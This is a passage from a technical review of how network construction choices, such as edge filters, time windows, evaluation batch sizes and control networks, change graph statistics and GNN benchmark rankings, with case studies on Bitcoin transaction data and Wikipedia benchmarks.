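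At the 0.05 level, the disparity filter keeps the tie to the administrator. Assuming the colleague gets similar numbers of messages from about 20 people, the tie to the colleague does not stand out from either end, so the filter drops it. The noise-corrected filter keeps the tie to the colleague and drops the tie to the administrator. Over a whole network, the disparity filter tends to leave hubs with spokes, and the noise-corrected filter tends to leave groups of smaller nodes tied to one another. An analyst studying how information reaches the administrator would want the disparity filter, and one looking for working groups would want the noise-corrected filter.

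Coscia and Neffke give evidence that their noise-corrected filter is better in general. In artificial networks where they knew the true edges, a plain threshold and the disparity filter did best when there was very little noise, and the noise-corrected filter did better as noise increased. They also predicted how many US workers would switch between two occupations from the number of skills the occupations share. The correlation was 0.390 over all pairs of occupations, 0.431 over the pairs the disparity filter kept, and 0.454 over the pairs the noise-corrected filter kept. These correlations are hard to compare because each covers a different set of pairs, so a filter could score higher by discarding the pairs that are hard to predict.

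Both filters also test each edge at least once. Neal calculates that with 9,678 air routes and a significance level of 0.001, a backbone is almost certain to include at least one edge that passed by chance. Correcting for the number of tests makes the backbone much sparser, although the hubs remained visible in the airport data.

### When the filter changes the finding

In the airport data, the filter affects a substantive conclusion. Network researchers often ask whether the number of edges per node follows a power law, in which a few nodes have very many edges and most have few. Serrano and colleagues report that the full network of US air routes in 2006 did not follow a pure power law, but clearly did after the disparity filter was applied. A global threshold left a distribution much like the original, but with a sharp cut-off at the top.

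The choice of filter can change how strongly a network appears to divide into groups. Neal built a network of 105 US senators from the 3,665 bills they sponsored in 2017 and 2018, and measured its modularity by party, which is high when edges fall within parties more often than expected by chance. The unfiltered projection had a modularity of 0.18 and the disparity backbone 0.24. A filter designed for projections, which accounts for how many bills each senator sponsored and how many sponsors each bill had, gave 0.47. Neal prefers this filter partly because it shows the known polarization of the Senate. There is also a good independent reason to prefer it, because it uses information that the projection discards. But a researcher trying to find out how polarized the Senate is could not justify the filter by the polarization it shows.

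Coscia and Rossi compared filters and projections more systematically, using links that 3,853 Twitter users shared to 19,108 websites before Italy's 2018 election. They combined the four projections with a global threshold, the disparity filter and the noise-corrected filter, and applied nine cut-offs to each combination, producing 108 networks of websites. With the noise-corrected filter, the clustering coefficient (the share of connected triples that form triangles) was close to 1 for the hyperbolic projection and close to 0 for YCN. Within each combination, the coefficient's standard deviation across cut-offs was only about 0.03 on average. Modularity also varied more between combinations than within them. The noise-corrected filter left the most websites with at least one edge.

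Coscia and Rossi conclude that the cut-off matters less than the method, but in their results, stricter cut-offs with a global threshold or the disparity filter generally produced networks more dominated by a central hub. The noise-corrected filter gave low centralization at every cut-off, except with YCN, which already corrects for how active each node is before the filter does so again. They advise against measuring centralization in a network whose filter tends to create it. Their conclusion also applies only to the cut-offs they tried, which they chose so that every combination kept a similar number of edges. When De Choudhury and colleagues tested a wide range of cut-offs on the university emails, the cut-off alone changed clustering considerably.

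### Keyword networks from Twitter and Scopus

In their main experiments, Nevin and colleagues filtered nodes rather than edges. They built networks of keywords from 8,616 tweets by politicians and from 25,000 abstracts on climate change in Scopus, a database of research papers. An edge's weight is the number of tweets or abstracts in which its two keywords appear together. They varied how many words a keyword could have and, for Twitter, how relevant a keyword had to be if it appeared only once.

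In the Twitter data, allowing keywords of up to three words instead of one increased the number of nodes from 12,331 to 27,859, while a relevance cut-off reduced the one-word network to 4,362 nodes. Requiring at least two words per keyword split the network into disconnected pieces, and with three-word keywords only, the largest piece had 7 of 5,230 nodes. The distribution of nodes' total edge weights changed less than the distribution of their edge counts, so keeping the weights made a summary of the network more stable in this case.

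The rankings of the most important keywords on Twitter were also similar across settings. They scored 0.77 to 0.98 on the measure Nevin and colleagues used, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means lists with nothing in common. In Scopus, the score fell to 0.27 between networks with keywords of one to three words and those with keywords of two or three words, and to 0 between networks that could not share any keywords. The number of large communities rose from four to six as the minimum keyword length increased from one word to three, but the Scopus networks stayed connected at every setting.

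The contrast between the Twitter and Scopus rankings is partly due to which networks Nevin and colleagues compared. For Twitter, they ranked keywords only in networks that included single words, because the others had fragmented. In Scopus networks with the same settings, agreement ranged from 0.64 to nearly 1, so the Scopus rankings were less stable than the Twitter rankings, but by less than the lowest scores across all settings suggest.

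### Weights and direction in prediction

Filtering does not always change a model's score much. In *GraphDerm*, Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues (2025) classified skin lesions with a GNN on a network of images, with edges weighted by similarity in features such as the patient's age and the size of the lesion. They report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.981 with every edge and 0.979 after a threshold removed about three quarters of them. A model with only the images scored 0.944, lower than the GNN with or without the threshold. But the image-only model also lacked the patients' details, so some of the gain may come from those details rather than from joining the images into a network.

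Vital, Silva and Amancio (2026), in *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG*, varied both weights and direction. They took 35,354 papers from a materials science journal and predicted which would be among the most cited 20% of their cohort in each year after publication. One network joined papers by citations and the other joined each paper to the earlier papers with the most similar abstracts. They built each network with and without direction, and with and without weights based on the similarity of the abstracts. A neural network then made predictions from random-walk representations of the nodes, either alone or together with a numerical representation of the abstract. The best AUCs were approximately:

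| Network | Edges only | Edges and text |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Similar abstracts | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Direction made a substantial difference in the citation network but little in the similarity network. Without direction, a citation network doesn't distinguish the papers that a paper cites from the papers that cite it, and neither does Kipf and Welling's version of Cora. Weights had a small and inconsistent effect in both networks, and the unweighted version sometimes did better. This result for weights covers only one kind, which adds little when the model also has the abstracts.

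The citation network's advantage warrants some caution because the network may contain some of the citations that the model is supposed to predict. Vital and colleagues allowed no edges from a paper to a later one, but a later paper's citation of an earlier one is still an edge. They do not describe rebuilding the network for each prediction date, which would be necessary to exclude the citations being predicted.

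The better network also depended on the model. When Vital and colleagues gave the small language model GPT-5.4 Nano a paper and some of its neighbours, it scored about 0.65 with neighbours from the similarity network and 0.62 with neighbours from the citation network. The larger GPT-5.5 did best with no neighbours, scoring 0.87, compared with 0.84 when it was also given neighbours from the citation network. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.5's training data may have included information about some of these papers, so its score may partly reflect memory of how well known the papers became.

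## Time windows and snapshots

Emails, phone calls and payments happen at particular times, so an analyst who builds a network from them has to decide how to represent that timing. The analyst can combine all the events from a period into a single network, or divide the period into shorter windows and build a separate network, or snapshot, from each. A third option is to keep an event stream, which is a list of events in time order, for the model to process.

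Single networks and snapshots need a window length and a starting point. Snapshots can overlap. For example, 30-day windows that start a week apart share 23 days. Decay gives older events less weight. If the half-life is 30 days, an email sent 60 days ago has a quarter of the weight of one sent today. Models usually process event streams in batches, which also act as windows.

### What a weekly network loses

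Suppose B meets C on Monday and A meets B on Tuesday. A network for the whole week has the edges A–B and B–C, and therefore a path from A to C. But nothing could have passed from A to C through these meetings, because B met C before meeting A. A rumour could only have travelled from C to A. The weekly network does not distinguish the two directions, and a two-layer GNN would mix A's features into C's representation as readily as the reverse. Daily snapshots preserve the order. The day on which the week starts also affects the result. If weeks run from Tuesday to Monday, the two meetings fall in different networks, and neither has a path between A and C.

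Long paths generated without regard to timestamps almost never follow a possible time order. *Tempest* (Salehin, Parisis and Berthouze, 2026) describes software that generates random walks that only move forward in time, and compares it with two programs that ignore timestamps. Each program generated 10 million walks of length 80 on each of four datasets. For both programs that ignored timestamps, 0.0% of the walks were in a possible time order. A two-step path would be in order about half the time, but ten events in random order fall in the right sequence only about once in 3.6 million tries, so the result is unsurprising for walks of this length.

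A long window erases order and can also merge periods in which the network differed, such as a school term and the holiday after it. A short window misses ties that still existed but were inactive during it, so the networks are sparse and differ from one another partly by chance. *Handling oversampling in dynamic networks using link prediction* (2015) treats this as noise from sampling a network more finely than it changes.

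### Six months of phone calls

In *Effects of time window size and placement*, Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012) studied both problems using 170 million calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator. Earlier researchers had built call networks from periods ranging from a day to several months, often because those were the data they had. Krings and colleagues linked two customers if they had at least one call in the window, then lengthened the window step by step.

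| Property of the network | Window length |
|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient peaks | About 9 days |
| 90% of customers have appeared | About 30 days |
| Consecutive windows are most alike | About 30 days |
| 90% of the six-month edges have appeared | About 149 days |
| Average number of contacts stops growing | Not within 180 days |

The clustering coefficient peaks early because people call their closest contacts most often, and those contacts tend to know each other. Weaker ties and one-off calls, such as to a dentist, appear later and form fewer triangles. Krings and colleagues compared consecutive windows by dividing the number of edges present in both by the number present in either. The peak at 30 days is an average over few comparisons, since six months contain only six 30-day windows. The figure of 149 days depends on when the records end, and would be higher if they covered a full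 year.

Krings and colleagues conclude that the question of a correct window length is "ill-posed" because different features of the network emerge at different lengths. They expect other communication networks to show the same general pattern, but not necessarily at the same numbers of days.

The placement of the window also mattered. The largest connected piece of the network grew more slowly than in a version with shuffled call times when the window began at a weekend, and faster when it began on a weekday. Krings and colleagues infer that weekend calls go more often to friends and relatives within one circle, while weekday calls more often connect separate circles. Networks from the Christmas period also differed clearly from those just before and after. An analyst with only one snapshot from November and one from December could easily mistake the holiday's effect for a lasting change.

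### A week or a year of shipping

In shipping data, the window length can reverse a finding. Xu (2017), in *Representing Big Data as Networks*, reviewed eight studies that built networks from the same source of ship movements and found that no two used exactly the same method. Xu then varied one choice at a time. To compare window lengths, Xu drew an edge from each port to a ship's next port of call and started every window in May 2012.

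| Window | Ports | Edges | Mean shortest path | Mean edge length (km) | Hub correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2,000 | 9,300 | 6.57 | 601 | 0.21 |
| One month | 2,730 | 40,400 | 3.62 | 1,370 | −0.28 |
| Six months | 3,340 | 129,000 | 2.94 | 2,350 | −0.69 |
| One year | 3,600 | 185,000 | 2.83 | 2,600 | −0.76 |

The hub correlation compares the number of edges each port has with the average number its neighbours have. With a week of data, well-connected ports appear to trade mostly with each other, but with a month or more they appear to trade mostly with minor ports. A related measure that compares the two ends of each edge also changed sign, but stayed close to zero (0.09 for a week and −0.03 for a year).

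The short windows are biased as well as sparse. A voyage produces an edge only if both port calls fall inside the window, so a one-week window captures mainly short trips, and its average edge is less than a quarter as long as in the yearly network. This bias also affects clustering. Two weeks of data gave three clusters, each within a continent, while the longest windows grouped the west coast of North America with Asia.

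Xu's wider interest was in invasive species that travel on ships. The shortest path between two ports indicates the fewest voyages that could carry a species from one to the other. The yearly network suggests about three voyages and the weekly network between six and seven. The yearly figure may be too low because some paths in that network, like the one from A to C, may require a later voyage to happen before an earlier one.

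The window's starting point made less difference than its length. Across twelve one-month networks, the number of edges ranged from about 37,000 in January to 40,500 in June. Six full-year networks that started between 1997 and 2012 had mean shortest path lengths of 2.83 to 2.93.

### Changing a model's history

An analyst who wants to predict something can choose the window that gives the best predictions, as De Choudhury and colleagues proposed for email thresholds. *Handling oversampling in dynamic networks using link prediction* (2015) does this with link prediction, but leaves open whether the same window would work best for different tasks. *A supervised approach to time scale detection in dynamic networks* (2017) adds predicting nodes' attributes and detecting moments of change.

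In link prediction over time, the choice of window can change the model's history, meaning the past events it uses, as when an analyst predicts tomorrow's emails from the last week instead of the last year. It can also change the task, as when the analyst predicts the next month's emails instead of tomorrow's. A higher score means better predictions of the same thing if only the history changes, but if the task changes, it may only mean that the new task is easier.

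Karmim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal receptive field in dynamic graph learning*, varied how many past snapshots five models could use to predict the edges in the next snapshot. One of the models, EdgeBank, is a simple baseline that predicts that edges seen before will appear again. The score is average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve and is about 50 for random guessing here.

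On yearly networks of countries that voted "yes" together at the United Nations, EdgeBank scored 61.2 with the full history of up to 72 years, the lowest of the five models. With only the latest year, it scored 97.3, the highest by more than nine points. Countries that voted together decades ago may no longer agree, so old edges worsen the predictions of a model that keeps them all. On private messages between students, EdgeBank's score instead fell from 76.3 with the full history to 55.1 with only the latest snapshot, while the score of EGCN, a GNN whose parameters change over time, rose from 54.3 to 84.9. The best length of history therefore depends on both the model and the data.

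Karmim and colleagues also report average gains of 0.6 to 3.4 points from using the best history length for each model and dataset. These gains are probably overestimated. The best length scored at least as well as the full history in all 50 cases, which suggests that they chose it using the test scores.

Salehin and colleagues also varied only how much history the model used. They divided the time span of each of three datasets into 100 equal batches, and after each training batch they updated the node representations using random walks over the last 1 to 10 batches. AUC on later edges was highest with a window of one or two batches, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that longer windows repeatedly sample the same stale events and dilute the recent ones. But the representations carry over between updates, so a model with a one-batch window still retains some information from earlier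 batches. The result therefore supports short windows for models that are updated often, but may not hold for a model trained once. On the review dataset, AUC with a one-batch window was only 0.535, barely better than chance.

### Batches as hidden windows

A model that processes an event stream usually scores events in batches, because handling them one at a time is slow. It scores every event in a batch before using any of them to update its stored state. With a batch size of 200, the model predicts the last event without information from the 199 before it. A larger batch therefore makes the model predict further ahead, even though the test events are the same.

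Chmura, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a GNN called TGAT in their paper on *TGM*, a software library for networks that change over time. The data were a month of Wikipedia edits, with each edit recorded as an edge between an editor and an article. They scored TGAT by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real edge, the model ranks the true partner among false candidates, and the MRR is the average of one divided by that rank. If the true partners come first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

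| Evaluation batch | TGAT's MRR |
|---|---|
| 1 event | 0.449 |
| 50 events | 0.414 |
| 100 events | 0.414 |
| 200 events | 0.403 |
| One hour | 0.402 |
| One day | 0.349 |

Daily batches reduced the score by 22% compared with single events. Hourly batches and batches of 200 edits gave nearly the same score because an hour contains about 210 edits on average. These results cover one model and one dataset, so they do not show whether batch size changes which model is best.

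Chmura and colleagues also varied the length of snapshots. On Reddit data, a graph convolutional network had an MRR of 0.529 with hourly snapshots and 0.191 with weekly ones. This comparison mixes the two kinds of change, because a weekly snapshot hides the order of events within the week, and a model that uses only completed snapshots also predicts from older information.

Some models are less sensitive to batch size. *Learning Long Range Spatio-Temporal Representations over Continuous Time Dynamic Graphs* (2026) reports that its model's AUC changed only marginally with batches of 64, 128 and 200 on four datasets. But that range is narrow, and TGAT's score also changed little between 50 and 200. Large batches make training faster, so several research groups are trying to reduce the loss in performance they cause. *A Batch-Insensitive Dynamic GNN Approach to Address Temporal Discontinuity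 in Graph Streams* (2025) reports a method that allows batches up to 11 times larger on the Wikipedia data, and *AnchorRM* (2026) tests batch sizes from 100 to 4,000.

### Fixed time or a fixed number of events

A batch with a fixed number of events can also cover very different lengths of time. Lampert, Blöcker and Scholtes (2024), in *From Link Prediction to Forecasting*, give the example of Enron's emails, where the second half of the test period lasted 117 days but contained only five batches of 200 emails, one of which spanned 73 days. They call batch size a hidden hyperparameter, because a researcher who tunes it separately for each model gives the models different tasks. On Myket, a record of Android app installs, which occur about every 30 seconds, a model predicts who will install what in the next hour if the batch size is 120, or in the next day if it is 2,880.

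They propose evaluating models on windows of fixed duration instead. To test the difference, they trained nine models on 14 datasets using batches of 200, then scored each trained model both ways. For the eight event streams, they chose windows averaging about 200 events. Scores barely changed where activity was steady, as on Reddit, but changed by up to 17.5% on the Enron emails.

The six snapshot datasets had another problem. A year of UN votes contains about 14,000 edges with the same date, so batches of 200 split it into about 70 pieces. Three of the models, JODIE, DyRep and TGN, keep a running memory of each node and update it after every batch. They could therefore use some of a year's votes to predict the rest of that year's votes. Unlike training with sight of test-period edges, this leak occurs during the evaluation itself. Making each year a single window removes it. The percentage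 changes that Lampert and colleagues report imply roughly these AUCs, on a scale where 50 is chance:

| Model | Keeps a memory | Batches of 200 | One-year windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBank | No | 90 | 90 |
| JODIE | Yes | 74 | 54 |
| DyRep | Yes | 73 | 52 |
| TGN | Yes | 70 | 51 |
| DyGFormer | No | 63 | 65 |
| GraphMixer | No | 56 | 57 |

DyGFormer and GraphMixer overtook all three memory models. Lampert and colleagues confirmed the cause by shuffling the edges within each snapshot, which lowered scores with batches but not with fixed windows. The memory models might do better if they were also trained on fixed windows, since training on batches may have made them dependent on the leak.

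The top-ranked model was more stable than the order of the models below it. By the same calculation, the same model came first under both methods on 12 of the 14 datasets, and on the other two, Reddit and Myket, the leaders were too close to separate. But changing the batch size could remove a lead. On a dataset of messages between students at a University of California campus, JODIE was ahead of GraphMixer by nearly three points with batches of 200, but the two tied at 79.9 with batches of 800.

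Lampert and colleagues then replaced the matched windows with time horizons that suited each application, and the best model changed on Myket and on LastFM, a record of people's music listening. Changing the horizon changes the task, so both rankings can be right. The best model for predicting which app someone will install in the next few minutes may not be the best for predicting what they will install in the next day.

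## When a construction choice reverses a model ranking

A construction choice can change every model's score without changing which model is best. If a stricter edge rule lowers the scores of three GNNs by four points each, the same GNN is best on either network. But the best GNN may change if the rule lowers one score by ten points and another by four. Researchers who compare the models on only one network can't tell whether a different rule would change which is best.

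### Changes in score and changes in order

The invented scores below include both cases. A, B and C are GNNs, and D is a feature-only baseline.

| Model | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| D (features only) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each GNN scores 0.04 lower on network 2 than on network 1, and the ranking stays A, B, C, D. On network 3, the ranking is B, A, D, C.

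Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every pair of models, and let $P$ be the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ the number that come in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Four models make six pairs. The rankings from networks 1 and 2 match on all six pairs, so tau is 1. The rankings from networks 1 and 3 match on four pairs and differ on two (A with B, and C with D), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

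A tau of 0.33 means little with only four models, because two random orderings would agree at least that well in 9 cases out of 24. Tau also ignores where a swap happens and how large the gap is. The swaps at the top and bottom of this ranking lower tau by the same amount, but the top one changes which model a researcher would use, while the bottom one only changes whether the weakest GNN beats the features.

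To see what produces a reversal, write the score of model $m$ on network $g$ as a sum of four parts:

$$s_{mg} = \mu + a_m + b_g + c_{mg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and networks, $a_m$ is how much better than average the model is, and $b_g$ is how much easier than average the network is. The remainder, $c_{mg}$, is the model-by-construction interaction, meaning how much better or worse this model does on this network than the other parts would predict. The gap between models $m$ and $n$ on network $g$ is then

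$$s_{mg} - s_{ng} = (a_m - a_n) + (c_{mg} - c_{ng})$$

Because $b_g$ cancels, a network that is equally harder for every model cannot change their order. Only the interaction can change it, by shifting the gap against the leading model by more than the size of the gap. In the example, A leads B by 0.04 on network 1 but loses 0.06 more than B on network 3, so B overtakes it. A leads D by 0.14 on network 1 and loses 0.10 of that lead on network 3, so A stays ahead.

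A feature-only baseline gets the same score on every network with the same nodes and features, so when a construction choice lowers a GNN's score, the GNN's lead over the baseline shrinks by the same amount. The scores of two GNNs are more likely to rise and fall together, so construction choices are especially likely to affect comparisons between GNNs and baselines. For example, Pranjić and colleagues' clusters of Reddit titles were worse than k-means when the network was built with ten neighbours and better when it was built with fifteen. The ranking still holds if the gap is large enough, as XGBoost's lead was in Qi and colleagues' network of grant-winning firms.

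Changing the random seed can also reverse a ranking, so a researcher should check that a reversal is larger than the variation between seeds before attributing it to the edges.

### What control networks isolate

When a GNN performs worse than a feature-only baseline, the edges may be unhelpful, or the GNN may use the features less effectively. Control networks help separate these explanations. The researcher replaces the edges and keeps the nodes, features, labels and type of model the same.

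| Control | What the model still gets | What a gap from the real network measures |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | Each node's own features | Everything the edges contribute |
| Shuffled edges | The same number of edges, between random nodes | The contribution of who connects to whom |
| Complete graph | An edge between every two nodes | The contribution of having only some edges and not others |

The six-person message data illustrate how to read these controls. Suppose the single averaging layer again uses one feature that matches each person's label perfectly. The model can separate all six people with no edges, but nobody with a complete graph, because everyone gets 0.5. The one-message network, which left four people with the same value, falls between these two controls, so its edges make the model perform worse. The five-message network does exactly as well as no edges because the feature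 already contains everything the model needs.

One way to shuffle edges is to give each one random new endpoints, which preserves only the total number of edges. Another is to swap endpoints between pairs of edges. This also preserves how many edges each node has, so it separates the effect of which neighbours a node has from the effect of how many it has.

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, turned these controls into RINGS, a framework for evaluating datasets. They applied it to 13 popular datasets for graph classification, where each network has a single label, such as whether a molecule has some property. For each dataset, they made versions with no edges, random edges or edges between every pair of nodes, plus two versions that altered the features instead of the edges. They tuned three kinds of GNN separately on every version. Settings chosen for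 the real edges would have put the controls at a disadvantage. They then ran the best model for each version 100 times and tested whether the distributions of scores differed.

The real data beat every control, by both accuracy and AUC, on only three of the 13 datasets. On DD, a collection of protein structures, random edges beat the real ones. On Enzymes, the real edges did better than random edges but worse than no edges. A researcher who had compared them only with random edges would have concluded that the real edges were useful, and one who had compared them only with no edges would have missed that they contain some information. On Peptides, the real edges had the highest accuracy, but the complete graph had the highest AUC.

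Coupette and colleagues note that if the real network does no better than a control, its edges may contain nothing useful for the task, or only what the features already provide. The edges might still be useful for another task, and for DD and two Reddit datasets the researchers recommend finding a better-suited task instead of discarding the data. Their results do not show whether the ranking of the three GNNs changed, because they chose the best GNN separately for each version of each dataset.

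### Bitcoin transactions and the Random Forest

A much-discussed case comes from a network of Bitcoin transactions that Weber, Weidele and colleagues released with the company Elliptic in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019). Its nodes are 203,769 transactions, and its edges are flows of money from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions illicit and 42,019 licit. The data are divided into 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, each covering less than three hours. No edge connects one snapshot to another. Models usually train on the first 34 snapshots and predict labels in the last 15.

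Maganti compared several GNNs on this network with two feature-only baselines: an MLP and a Random Forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For most runs, training hid the test period completely, and GraphSAGE was also trained with the test period's nodes and edges visible, though not their labels. The scores are F1 for illicit transactions, averaged over ten seeds:

| Model | Uses edges | Test period in training | F1 |
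|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | No | Hidden | 0.821 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | Hidden | 0.689 |
| GAT | Yes | Hidden | 0.610 |
| MLP | No | Hidden | 0.549 |
| GCN | Yes | Hidden | 0.503 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | Visible | 0.294 |

Random Forest wins easily whether the test period is hidden or visible during training. But GraphSAGE scores well above the MLP when the test period is hidden and well below it when the test period is visible, so this choice reverses their ranking. In an earlier draft, where the models were trained on random batches of nodes, the MLP was also ahead, by 0.744 to 0.697. The MLP never uses edges, so hiding them cannot explain its fall from 0.744 to 0.549.

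Maganti then changed the edges and retrained GraphSAGE. The model scored 0.290 with the real network, 0.316 with no edges and 0.380 with shuffled edges. Maganti concludes that the real transaction network is harmful and that random connections are better.

### Which protocol produced the shuffled-edge result

Maganti describes the shuffling experiment as inductive, meaning that training hid the test period. The scores on the real edges suggest that it did not:

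| GraphSAGE on the real edges | F1 | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period hidden | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.928 |
| Test period visible | 0.294 | 0.182 | 0.846 |
| Shuffling experiment | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.847 |

The third row almost exactly matches the second and is far from the first, so the experiment most likely left the test period visible. If so, it shows shuffled edges beating real ones only under a protocol that Maganti rejects.

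Another experiment in the same paper gives a better control. With the test period hidden, Maganti trained GraphSAGE once with its edges and once without, and gave the resulting node representations to a Random Forest. The F1 was 0.684 with edges and 0.649 without. When the Random Forest also had the original features, the scores were 0.699 and 0.680. The real edges helped a little in both comparisons, but all four scores were well below the 0.823 that a Random Forest got from the original features alone. Maganti reports no run with shuffled edges under this stricter protocol, so whether random edges would do better remains open.

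The same problem affects the paper's comparison of alternative networks. The best one connects each transaction to the three most similar transactions in the next snapshot, and it raised GraphSAGE's F1 from 0.290 to 0.549. Maganti does not specify which data were available during training in this comparison, but the starting score of 0.290 again suggests that they included the test period. Keeping the real edges and excluding the test period from training raises F1 further, to 0.689. If messages pass both ways along the new edges, as they do in Maganti's version of the real network, each prediction also uses transactions from two weeks later, which a working fraud detector would not have.

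Maganti concludes from this comparison that the choice of network matters more than the choice of GNN, because switching GNNs on a fixed network changed F1 by at most 10%. But in the paper's main benchmark, GraphSAGE's F1 is 37% higher than GCN's on the same edges. The paper's results therefore contradict the conclusion when the test period is hidden, though it may hold when the test period is visible.

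The explanation for GraphSAGE's low score of 0.294 is also doubtful. Maganti attributes it to edges that carry test-period information into training nodes, but no such edges exist, because the snapshots are disconnected. A training node has the same neighbours under both protocols. Test-period information could still reach the model through batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the model using their average and spread over all the nodes it is processing, including any from the test period. Batch normalization can have effects this large when data change over time. In an experiment on relational databases, Nguyen, Dwivedi and Gust (2026), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning*, found that removing it raised a model's test AUC from 0.224 to 0.886. Their case differs because the averages came from the training period alone, so it only makes batch normalization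 a plausible cause of the low score on Elliptic.

Maganti also stopped training each neural network when its F1 on the test period stopped improving. This gave the neural networks an unfair advantage, because the test data helped choose the final version of each model. Random Forest came first without this advantage, so the flaw does not cast doubt on its lead over the GNNs. It does make the order among the neural networks and the smaller gaps between different sets of edges less certain.

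### Random Forest was already ahead in 2019

Maganti presents the Random Forest's victory as overturning a consensus that GNNs beat feature-only baselines on this dataset, and attributes to Weber and colleagues an F1 of 0.64 for Random Forest and 0.70 for their graph model. The original paper reports different numbers:

| Model | Local features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.694 | 0.788 |
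| Random Forest plus GCN representations | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| MLP | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 0.457 | 0.481 |

Weber and colleagues' plain GCN scored 0.628, and their Skip-GCN, which also feeds the original features into the last layer, scored 0.705. They concluded that Random Forest was superior, and the survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) repeated that it performed best. Weber and colleagues describe their GCN as trained without the test snapshots, whereas Maganti lists it as trained on the full network. Maganti's ranking of Random Forest above the GNNs replicates Weber and colleagues' result with more seeds, and the ranking has now held in two studies with different GNNs and training settings.

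Even the "features only" Random Forest uses the network indirectly, because 72 of its 166 features summarize a transaction's neighbours, for example by the largest fee among them. Without those summaries, its F1 falls to 0.694, slightly below Skip-GCN's 0.705. That gap is too small to count as a reversal, but the baseline's lead depends on network information that an analyst had already turned into features.

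The features also describe a fuller network than the one the GNNs receive. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) identified more than 90% of the features by matching the anonymous transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger. They found that the neighbour summaries cover all of a transaction's neighbours on the ledger, while the released edges include only neighbours from the same snapshot of less than three hours. Some transactions therefore appear to have no source of funds. This narrow time window may partly explain why GNNs perform poorly on these edges. Šafář and colleagues recommend including every transaction within a fixed number of steps of a labelled one, which would give a GNN with that many layers everything it can use.

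They also found a problem that affects every model. Of the 94 features described as local, only the first 21 describe the transaction itself. The rest summarize the Bitcoin addresses involved, such as the total each address ever received, and Elliptic computed those totals at a date after the test period. An address that appears in both training and test transactions contributes the same values to both, and the labels also come from the addresses. A model can therefore score well by recognizing addresses from the training data.

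GNNs and Random Forest both receive these features, so the leak does not by itself explain the ranking. But decision trees are good at singling out particular values, so Random Forest may benefit more from the leaked features than a GNN that averages over neighbours. The size of Random Forest's lead remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with features computed only from earlier data.

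A related dataset gives some idea of how much could change. Elliptic++ asks models to classify addresses instead of transactions, and its usual split between training and test data follows the order of the file, not time. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, recomputed its 55 features from the ledger and compared two models that use no edges:

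| Split | Features | Random Forest F1 | Logistic regression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By file order | As released | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| By time | As released | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| By time | Recomputed from data available at the time | 0.291 | 0.285 |

Splitting by time removes Random Forest's large lead. Which model then scores higher depends on the features, but the gap is smaller than Random Forest's variation between seeds, so the two are best called tied. The split causes nearly all the drop, since recomputing the features changed only 1.45% of the training addresses. This result does not directly apply to the transaction data, where researchers already split by time and the leak through features is much more widespread.

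### Duplicate nodes and a ranking that held

An older dispute concerned Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages used to test GNNs on heterophilic data, in which connected nodes tend to have different labels. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov and colleagues (2023) showed that both networks contain many duplicate nodes. With copies of the same node in the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorizing. Removing the duplicates strongly affected the models' scores. Platonov and colleagues therefore proposed new benchmarks, including Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings, and found that standard GNNs almost always beat models designed for heterophilic data.

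Roman-Empire is an unusual network built from the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire. Its nodes are the article's words, and an edge joins two words that are next to each other or grammatically linked. The task is to predict each word's grammatical role. In Amazon-Ratings, the nodes are products, the edges connect products that customers often buy together, and the task is to predict each product's average rating.

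Maji, Gaur and Durai (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Features*, used these two benchmarks to test whether model rankings hold when the nodes' features change. They rebuilt both networks and gave the nodes several alternative representations of their text. The simplest, fastText, assigns a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while language models such as BERT also use the surrounding sentence. They then trained seven GNNs and an MLP on every version, choosing each model's settings separately for each representation.

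On Roman-Empire, taking context into account raised the score of GAT by 13.67 percentage points, H2GCN by 8.77 and GCN-sep by 2.38. On Amazon-Ratings, where the text is only a short product title, GAT gained 6.78 points and GCN-sep 0.20. These differences between models are a large model-by-construction interaction, in the terms used above. The order of the models remained highly stable across representations, even though GAT gained about nine points more than GAT-sep, the strongest model on Roman-Empire.

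This is good evidence that scores can change by large and uneven amounts without reversing a ranking. It is less direct evidence about construction choices, because Maji and colleagues changed the features but not the edges. Better features help a model whatever a node's neighbours are like, whereas different edges can help one GNN and hurt another. The ranking may also have stayed steady because they retuned every model for each representation, so no model had to use settings chosen for different features. Changing the dataset affected the ranking more clearly than changing the representation did, since the strongest model was GAT-sep on Roman-Empire and GraphSAGE on Amazon-Ratings.

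### Nine ways to connect past outcomes

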